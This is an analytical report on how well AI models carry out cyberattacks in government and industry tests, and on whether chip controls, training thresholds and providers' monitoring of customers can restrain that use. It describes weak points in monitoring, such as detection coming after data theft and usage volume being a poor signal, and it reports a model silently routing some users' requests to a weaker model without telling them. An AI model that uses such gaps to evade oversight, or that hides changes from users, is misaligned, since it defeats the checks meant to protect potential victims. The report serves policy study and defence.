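An attacker who can't get the best model might spend more on an older one. Anthropic's Firefox test gives a rough idea of how much more. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for about $4,000. If it had the same small chance against every flaw in the test, reaching a 72% chance of exploiting a particular flaw would have cost about $2,500. Mythos Preview averaged a 72% chance with a single attempt, which cost very roughly $50 to $80.

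However, both of Opus 4.6's successes may have come from one or two easy flaws. If so, it would have had almost no chance against most of the others, and spending $2,500 would have achieved very little. A bigger budget can make up for a low success rate, but perhaps not for a task the model can't do at all. This matters for control because keeping the best models away from attackers might prevent some attacks completely or only make them more expensive.

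### A year of progress on security puzzles

Newer models can solve a larger share of AISI's CTFs (reach), solve them more often (reliability), and use fewer tokens to do so. McFadyen and colleagues found that the number of tokens written per solution fell by about 45% between April 2025 and April 2026, assuming the study used natural logarithms.

An attacker can make up for a model's lower reliability and efficiency by using a few times as many tokens. If the newest model solves a task in 90% of runs and the oldest in 68%, two runs of the oldest also give about a 90% chance of at least one success. If each of those runs takes 1.8 times as many tokens as a run of the newest model, the two together take 3.6 times as many.

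The older model may even cost less to run, because newer models often have a higher price per token. At the fivefold price difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, a newer model that used 45% fewer tokens would still cost 2.75 times as much per run. Reach, reliability and efficiency also improved more on harder tasks, so an attacker with an easy target has little reason to pay for the newest model.

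A bigger budget helps less when a task is beyond the weaker model's ability. AISI reported that no model could complete any of its expert-level CTFs before April 2025, but that a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. Still, a task that seems beyond a model may only need a longer run, since all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token cap.

AISI's time horizons suggest that a model needs roughly three times the token budget to match one released two to three months later. One recent model's horizon grew sixfold with 20 times the budget, so each doubling of the horizon took about 3.2 times as many tokens. With the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, newer models doubled the horizon every 67 to 91 days.

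If both patterns held, a model six months behind the best would need roughly 10 to 24 times as many tokens to match it, and a model a year behind would need roughly 100 to 550 times as many. To match the best model's performance with 50 million tokens, the model a year behind would need 5 billion to 28 billion. At the prices AISI paid in March 2026, that would cost about $1,000 to $33,000 per attempt.

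Many criminal groups could afford that. It is less certain that the old model would keep improving over such a long run, because older models gained less from extra tokens than newer ones did, and nobody has published runs close to that length.

### Where extra tokens stopped helping

Models differ in how much they gain from a large budget on "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, leveled off far below its limit of 10 million tokens, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI research group Epoch AI. The Decoder describes the newest models' progress on the same test as still climbing steeply past 1 million tokens.

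A larger budget would probably not have helped GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because both leveled off early in the attack. In AISI's April 2026 results, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps with a limit of 100 million tokens, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

A month after testing an early version of Mythos Preview, AISI published results for a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, and the early version had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer network.

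The improvement on "The Last Ones" could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, ten attempts each would still produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. The early version was also making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, while the newer one had leveled off close to the end of the attack. A longer run might have narrowed the gap.

By the summer, "The Last Ones" was no longer hard enough to distinguish well between the best models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation, so AISI needed a harder range to find out whether such models still differed.

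### One hardened network, three models

AISI built that range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not plant a route into it.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run.

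| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The press often cited that run, but the medians are a better guide to what an attacker should expect to pay.

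Spending more could make up for almost all of the measured difference between the two Astra models. Both succeeded in every run, so someone limited to GPT-6 Astra would pay about 2.6 times as much and wait about 2.8 times as long for the same result. But 11 or 12 runs are too few to detect a small difference in reliability. Twelve successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%.

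It is much less clear whether a bigger budget could make up for the difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a detailed account of the test, AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Thesis9 does not give the budget for Sol's runs. If each run cost only a few hundred dollars, Sol might still succeed with $5,000. Its failures would be stronger evidence of a real limit if each run had cost several thousand dollars.

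The number of attempts matters too. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true chance of success on each could have been as high as 22%, and at that rate ten attempts would produce at least one success more than 90% of the time. A rate that high seems unlikely when the two newer models never failed, but the test can't rule it out.

The way the Astra models got in suggests that Sol's token budget wasn't its only limitation. AISI saw the Astra models doing what it called "original and experimental security research", which it hadn't seen on its ranges before. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools instead of only applying known techniques. A model that can't do such research could use a larger budget to try more known techniques, but those might never be enough on a network with no planted weaknesses.

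OpenAI rated Sol "High" for hacking ability and has since rated the Astra models "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach Critical by developing zero-day exploits or by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results on Zero Energy evidence that the Astra models can carry out such attacks.

### Attacks on real software

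A simulated network may happen to suit one model's strengths. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite reduces that risk by using 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular sorted the challenges by expected difficulty before testing. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
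| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These labels were a poor guide to actual difficulty, since Sol did about as well on the Hard challenges as on the Easy ones. GPT-6 Astra improved most on the Easy challenges. In real products, even most of the challenges that Irregular expected to be easy had been too hard for Sol. On AISI's CTFs, by contrast, newer models improved most on the harder tasks, because earlier models could already solve many of the easy ones.

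GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Its successful runs were much cheaper than Sol's, assuming the same price per token. An attacker using Sol would therefore pay more to solve the challenges both models can solve, and might fail to solve the rest. GPT-6 Astra solved 52 additional challenges, but the results don't show how many of these Sol could have solved with a much larger budget.

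Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios, gives a better idea of what repeated attempts might achieve. Sol's average success rate was 27% and GPT-6 Astra's was 59%. If Sol had a 27% chance on every scenario, three attempts would give it a 61% chance of solving each one, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra had with one attempt. This is the best case for Sol, because its successes were probably concentrated on the easier scenarios. GPT-6 Astra also solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, so there is no evidence that Sol could solve it with repeated attempts.

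A new model doesn't always give attackers much more than the last one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compared Sol with the earlier GPT-5.5 and found that Sol's average cost per success was about the same or slightly higher. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws Sol found. Someone restricted to GPT-5.5 would have lost little when Sol came out but fallen far behind when GPT-6 Astra came out.

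Neither Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. But AISI counts Zero Energy as a hardened target, and GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run. Both findings can be true, because a company network gives an attacker many machines and settings to search for mistakes, while a single well-protected product may offer very few.

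### A better model or more spending?

Companies often start spending much more on security searches when a new model appears, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase in bugs found is due to the model. Epoch AI ran into this problem when it reviewed the evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026.

There was fairly clear evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend at writing exploits. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at exploitation.

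Some observers had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes the disagreement partly to tests of the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the benchmarks, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

No public benchmark for finding flaws was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws in real software that 21 organizations had made public, including companies that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

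Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models through Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software. Older models might have found many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found if companies had spent that much on them. The security startup AISLE said that some small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is much easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only weak evidence that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

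Epoch AI's other example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a "higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. This may mean the earlier tools were about as good at finding flaws, or only that curl had few flaws left to find.

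Settling the question would require testing an old model and a new one with the same budget on the same code, which must not have been searched before. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test came close to this. Mythos Preview took control of ten targets and Opus 4.6 took control of none, but success required exploiting a flaw as well as finding it.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in searching for flaws is that fewer of its reports are false. It is also better than earlier models at judging which flaws are serious, though software maintainers have often disagreed with its ratings. A defender using a weaker model can run more searches but has to pay people to check more bad reports. Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws may matter more to an attacker, because a working exploit confirms that the flaw is real.

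### From test networks to real ones

All three models tested on Zero Energy ran without the safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore apply to an attacker with unrestricted access to the models, and AISI warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use.

A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold separately in the next version.

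This mistake weakens the claim that the Astra models can break into a well-defended company from outside. It matters less for the comparison with Sol, which presumably had the same advantage and still failed. Real attackers often start with a foothold too, for example by using a stolen password.

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring the network or responding to attacks. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A larger network would give an attacker more possible ways in, but also more to search through. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, because they might do better if the testers put in more effort. That is a reasonable view of the models' underlying ability, but it doesn't mean they would succeed as often against a network with active defenders.

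Active defenders would also make it harder for a larger budget to make up for a weaker model. Suppose, for example, that a security team has a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour of an attack. An attack that took 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would go unnoticed 45% of the time. One that took 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would go unnoticed 11% of the time.

An attacker can pay for the extra tokens, but money doesn't restore the lost secrecy. A criminal who doesn't care which company they hit could attack about five similar networks with the slower model and have the same 45% chance of breaking into at least one. A spy agency after one particular company's secrets doesn't have that option, so it has more reason to want the best model.

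Newer models haven't clearly become better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's narrower tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but it succeeded at evasion only 52% of the time, compared with 51% for Sol. These were short, separate tasks, so they don't show how long either model could stay hidden in a real network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluators need to include active defenders, since the best models may soon solve nearly all tests without them.

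RAND also saw one model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. A weaker model might be able to finish an attack after a stronger one had completed the hardest steps. Tests that start every model from the same point would miss this and understate how useful the weaker model is.

Many real targets are much easier than Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In late September, there was still no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes.

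Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by November the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available attack software combined with cheap models or illegally resold access. For attacks like these, a weaker model is often good enough, and an attacker with more money can use it against more targets.

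## Can limits on computing power restrain offensive use?

Limits on computing power can slow the development of stronger hacking models and might restrain the largest attack campaigns. They can do little about a single attack, which costs too little and uses too few chips to fall under any of the rules described here.

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Its main tools are legal requirements for models trained with a lot of computing power, controls on chip exports, identity checks on people who rent computing power and, since November 2026, a US rule on remote access to chips. Governments designed most of these with training in mind.

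### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for regulating chips. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so people can copy them almost for free, and no government can be sure of getting every copy back.

Chips are physical objects, and large collections of them are easy to detect because they need huge buildings and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, most with a capacity above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Regulators can also count chips and look up how fast each one is.

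Finally, very few companies design or make advanced AI chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML could build. A government with influence over any of these companies could affect the supply of chips worldwide.

Excluding people has proved harder in practice. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. A company that couldn't buy the chips could also rent them in another country, which US export controls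 did not generally prevent until November 2026.

The case for regulating chips is also much weaker for small users. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that one person can run a model many times with far less computing power than it took to train, and that developers can often compress a model to run on more ordinary hardware. They expect compute governance to reveal who has the most capacity for running models, but to be less effective against small deployments. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. An attacker who spends tens of dollars on a run would fall well within that exemption.

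### What training thresholds count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and requires large developers above it to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither law caps the size of a model. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the government above the same 10^26 threshold, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked.

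The EU chose its threshold of 10^25 in 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The rules were due to become enforceable in August. The European Commission can change the threshold on its own authority but had not committed to doing so. In September, Ansari still gave 10^25 as the threshold in force.

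The political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising it would make sense if models of a given size had become less worrying. But there is also an argument for lowering it if users can get much more out of a model by running it for longer.

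A training threshold does not depend on how anyone runs the model, because the number of training operations is fixed once training ends. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations stays below the EU threshold whether a user gives it a thousand tokens or 50 million. The legal duties also fall on the developer, while someone else may choose and pay for the token budget. Ansari found that the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-binding approach all leave out inference.

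Adding each user's inference to the count would not bring attackers into view. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. An attempt of 50 million tokens, the budget in AISI's puzzle tests, then takes:

2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 10^19 operations

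That is a millionth of the EU threshold, and a model with ten times as many parameters would still use only a hundred-thousandth of it. Any threshold low enough to cover this attempt would also cover many programmers who use AI agents for ordinary work.

A threshold could instead count all the inference that anyone does with a model. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that running a leading commercial model for all its customers usually takes more computing power in total than training it did. Such a threshold would therefore cover every popular model, but it would not help identify the few customers who were carrying out attacks.

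### Ord's argument and the replies to it

Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, bases his case against training thresholds on research suggesting that ten times more inference often improves results as much as three to ten times more training. From this he takes a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference

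A model trained with 10^24 operations is below both the EU and the California thresholds. If someone runs it with 10^4 times the usual inference compute, then under the rule it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 operations, which is above both thresholds.

Raising the budget in hacking tests from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase. By Ord's rule, that is equivalent to about eight times as much training compute, so a model at one-eighth of the EU threshold could perform like a model at the threshold. The rule doesn't come from security tasks, though, so the gain there could be larger or smaller.

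Ord sees no simple fix, because current thresholds identify dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would have to identify dangerous uses, which are much harder to regulate. One possible compromise is a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained further to benefit from large amounts of inference. Ord admits this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

Ord also raises the most important objection to his own argument: many methods of using extra inference plateau. A model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing power. The hacking results support this objection for older models, since GPT-4o leveled off on AISI's simulated company network well before its budget ran out. If the ability to benefit from long runs comes mainly from training, a training threshold could still identify many of the models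 that benefit most.

But developers keep raising the plateaus. Ord's example is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computing power as the company's smallest reasoning model. All ten models in AISI's later puzzle tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. The objection therefore supports the thresholds best for old models, which regulators have the least reason to worry about.

Another reply is that a threshold only has to work as a first filter. Ansari describes several positions on this. Pistillo and colleagues accept thresholds if regulators also test what models can do and monitor them after release. Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to rely on. Erben and colleagues defend the EU's approach in detail, but their proposal covers only training and leaves inference as an open problem.

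The filter is still somewhat useful for controlling hacking. The models that broke into AISI's hardened network were almost certainly trained with far more than 10^25 operations, so a rule at that level would apply to their developers. The rule would give regulators a reason to ask for hacking tests at large token budgets, but it would not restrict what a customer did with the model afterwards.

Ord also thinks heavy inference could reduce some risks, because a stolen or downloadable model is less useful if it is expensive to run. But this does little to reduce the risk of hacking, because an attempt using 50 million tokens cost under $60 in AISI's tests, which a thief able to steal a leading model could surely afford.

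His point about the number of copies is more relevant. If a task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model at once. An attacker with a fixed supply of chips could then carry out fewer attacks at the same time, though this wouldn't prevent an individual attack. But inference is easier than training to spread over several sites, so inspectors would gain less by watching the largest data centres.

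### Who can buy or rent the chips

Export controls restrict who can own advanced chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires licences to ship them to China and some other countries. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences to send Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. BIS now considers those applications case by case.

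The change came with conditions, including testing in the United States, checks on customers' identity and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters must also give BIS lists of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

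Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, check their customers' identities and report very large usage to regulators. Such identity checks are often called "know your customer" rules, after the checks banks carry out. The 2023 executive order included them for foreign customers. The checks in the January rule are narrower because they are a condition of certain chip exports.

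Identity checks are most useful against someone who rents a large cluster for weeks. The cloud company already measures the customer's usage for billing, and it can cut the customer off. But it usually can't tell what the computation is for, because the instructions that reach a chip are too basic to show this, so a large security search could look much the same as a large attack.

Many attackers buy tokens from an AI company instead of renting chips. The AI company either owns its chips or rents them from a cloud company, which knows the AI company's identity but not the attacker's. Ansari notes that identity checks suit training because it involves a few identifiable customers running long jobs. Inference involves huge numbers of small requests, and software sends many of them automatically. Only the AI company can check those customers or review their requests.

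Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that commercial providers already use the basic technology for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model in its own data centre, where no outside provider can check its identity or refuse it service.

### The US rule on remote access

For years, US export rules covered shipping chips but not renting out their computing power through the cloud. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to an opinion that BIS issued in January 2009 and repeated in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if an exporter would have needed a licence to ship them to China.

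The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) says it is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located, and it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

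"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. Linked data centres that work as a single system are counted together. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. Data centres that already provided them with this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Stan notes that companies based in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports.

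TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In its January rule, BIS put the H200 below 21,000 TPP, so it takes more than 570 H200s to reach 12 million TPP. They would draw about one megawatt, a hundredth of the power of the giant data centres that Sastry and colleagues had in mind.

At 8 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, a data centre would take a little over six months to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than five years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The limit therefore allows a single site to train a fairly large model but makes training a much larger one there impractical. This fits the rule's stated aim, which Johnson quotes as making it harder for these companies "to train advanced SI models". SI, short for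 "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.

The same limit leaves room for many attacks. Inference often uses chips less efficiently, but even at 10% of full speed, the data centre could complete a 50-million-token attempt about every 67 seconds, or roughly 1,300 a day. Customers from the listed countries would have to share this capacity, but even a small share would be enough for a serious attacker.

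The rule also depends on where a company is based, regardless of how it uses the chips. It doesn't cover a criminal group in any other country, or one that buys tokens from an American AI company. That is reasonable for a rule meant to slow the development of models in China, but the rule can affect most attackers only indirectly, through the models available to them.

### What a campaign would cost

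Attacking thousands of targets costs far more than attacking one. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt per target and each attempt costs $60, the top of the range AISI paid for 50 million tokens in March 2026. The last column shows how long the campaign would take on a data centre at the US limit, under the same assumptions as before.

| Targets | Total cost | Operations | Time at the US limit |
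|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 10^19 | about 1 minute |
| 100 | $6,000 | 10^21 | about 2 hours |
| 10,000 | $600,000 | 10^23 | about 8 days |
| 1,000,000 | $60 million | 10^25 | about 2 years |

Only the campaign against a million targets uses enough operations to reach the EU threshold, and the EU doesn't count inference towards that threshold. The campaign against 10,000 targets would cost more than many criminals could raise at once, but it would occupy the data centre for just over a week.

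The total cost of a campaign may also matter less than it seems, because income grows with the number of attempts too. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each success costs $6,000 on average, however many targets there are. An attacker who earns $10,000 from each success would make a profit and could use it to pay for later attempts, while one who earns $3,000 would lose money even on a small campaign. The price of tokens therefore affects which attacks are worth making more than how many a profitable attacker can make.

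A limit on the number of chips would restrict even a profitable attacker, but only if it were very low. Ten thousand attempts a year would keep only about a dozen H200-class chips busy. Universities and ordinary companies own that many, and Sastry and colleagues want to leave such small users alone. Limits are more plausible for campaigns against millions of targets, which would need over a thousand such chips for a year. The attacker would have to own or rent them, and a cloud company could reasonably ask what they were for.

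### How much limits could help

Compute limits could help most by keeping strong models out of attackers' hands. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a model six months behind the best needs about 10 to 24 times as many tokens to match it. If chip controls set a developer back six months, an attacker who depends on its models would have to pay $600 to $1,440 for an attempt that would otherwise cost $60. A year's delay would raise the cost to thousands of dollars, and some attacks might be impossible at any price.

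Limits on running models seem unlikely to raise costs by that much. The delay would also give defenders time to use the stronger model to find and fix flaws. Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about AI in general. Any given ability gets cheaper each year, but the most capable models still need the most computing power, so regulators can hope to track the few organisations able to make them.

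However, chip controls can delay only developers that are short of chips. Neither these controls nor current training thresholds slow American developers. An attacker who gets access to a leading American model, for example through illegal resale, avoids the delay entirely. The benefit of chip controls therefore depends on how well the companies with the best models control who uses them.

Limits could also make chips scarcer, which would make tokens more expensive for everyone. But the success rate falls fairly slowly as the price rises. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 30% of the time at 50 million tokens. If the price of tokens rose tenfold and the attacker spent the same amount, the budget would buy only 5 million tokens and the success rate would fall to about 12%.

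That would be a serious setback for someone making thousands of attempts for small gains, since the cost of each success would rise by about two and a half times. An attacker with one valuable target would still pay $600 instead of $60, because a ransom or a stolen trade secret can be worth millions. Higher prices would mostly protect people and companies that aren't worth much to an attacker, which is still useful if there are very many of them.

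### Falling prices and defenders' needs

Any increase in cost would also be temporary. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model was falling about fourfold a year. If the cost of running a model of given ability fell as fast, the decline would cancel out a tenfold price increase in about 20 months. Better models can also lower the cost, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's hardened network. A limit on chips would therefore have to get stricter every year to have the same effect on attackers.

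Stricter limits would also hurt defenders, who need the same chips. OpenAI spent about $1.2 million searching for flaws in the core of Linux, the price of 20,000 attempts at $60 each. In a cloud company's usage records, such a search would look like a very large attack campaign. A limit based on volume could therefore stop defenders who search whole programs but not an attacker who needs only one way in.

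Governments could exempt defenders, but they would have to decide who counts as one. Large software companies would have little trouble getting permission. Volunteers who maintain important open-source programs might find it harder, and so might companies in countries that now need licences for chips.

Higher token prices might hurt defenders less than limits on volume would. Defenders also pay people to check and fix flaws, so doubling the price of tokens would less than double their total costs. Tokens are usually a larger share of an attacker's costs. Defenders who also use AI for most of the checking and fixing would have less of this advantage.

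Sastry and colleagues suggest using the computing power that governments can control to protect people from misuse of the rest. A government could, for example, pay to have widely used software searched for vulnerabilities, or give the software's maintainers time on public supercomputers. Defenders would benefit even if attackers had all the chips they needed.

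## Can AI companies find and stop offensive use by watching their customers?

AI companies can find some attackers among their customers and cut off their access, but in the best-documented cases the attackers had already stolen data by then. An AI company is still much more likely than a chip regulator to notice a single attack, because it can read what the customer asks the model to do.

### What a provider can see and do

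A provider, the company that runs a model for its customers, receives every request and produces every reply. When an agent uses a tool, it normally sends the result back to the model, so the provider can also see much of what the agent did and found. Billing records show who pays, how much each customer uses the model, and when.

A company can learn more from these records together than separately. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. Requests arrived several times per second, faster than a person could type them. The model also read far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen files.

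Providers know less about who their customers are. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on June 30.

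A provider can investigate past use only if it has kept records. Anthropic now stores all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, though some organisations have exemptions. Customers who use a model through another company's cloud can be harder to check. In October 2026, Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support human review of automated warnings, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

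A provider's mildest response to misuse is to refuse a single request. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and some also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and can block them. In Anthropic's apps, a request that Fable 5's classifiers flag goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic's safety documentation for the model, software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback. For more serious misuse, a provider can suspend the account, warn the victims and tell the authorities.

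*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 at first switched some requests about AI development to a weaker model without telling users. Anthropic apologised within days and made the switch visible. Those requests were not about hacking, but silent downgrades would be a serious problem for a security team too, because if a search found no flaws, the team couldn't tell whether the stronger model had run it.

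### Is heavy use a warning sign?

How much computing power a customer uses is, alone, a poor sign of an attack, because ordinary work can use far more. Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that GitHub spent about $120,000 on AI over three and a half months to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent. That would pay for 2,000 of AISI's 50-million-token attempts, even at $60 each.

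One engineer drove most of GitHub's project, so we can't tell the two cases apart by the number of people behind an account either. If GitHub spent money at a steady rate, an alarm set at $60 would have gone off within an hour and a half. An alarm set high enough not to go off during the project would also miss an attacker who made one $60 attempt on each of a thousand companies.

Anthropic's research also suggests that the number of attack techniques an account uses is a weak guide to the risk it poses. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (*r* =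 0.27) and explained about 7% of its variation.

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues think the group stood out because it had built a system that let the model carry out many stages of an attack with little human help.

The study counted techniques rather than tokens and included only accounts that Anthropic had already caught, so it can't show how attackers' total usage compares with that of ordinary customers. Knowing which product an account uses also does little to distinguish attackers from other customers, since 80% of the banned accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming agent.

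Users' requests were more informative. The 54 accounts that used a model to move between machines inside a network they had broken into had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts Anthropic banned. But they made up only 6.5% of the banned accounts, so a provider that looked only for this behaviour would have missed the other 93.5%.

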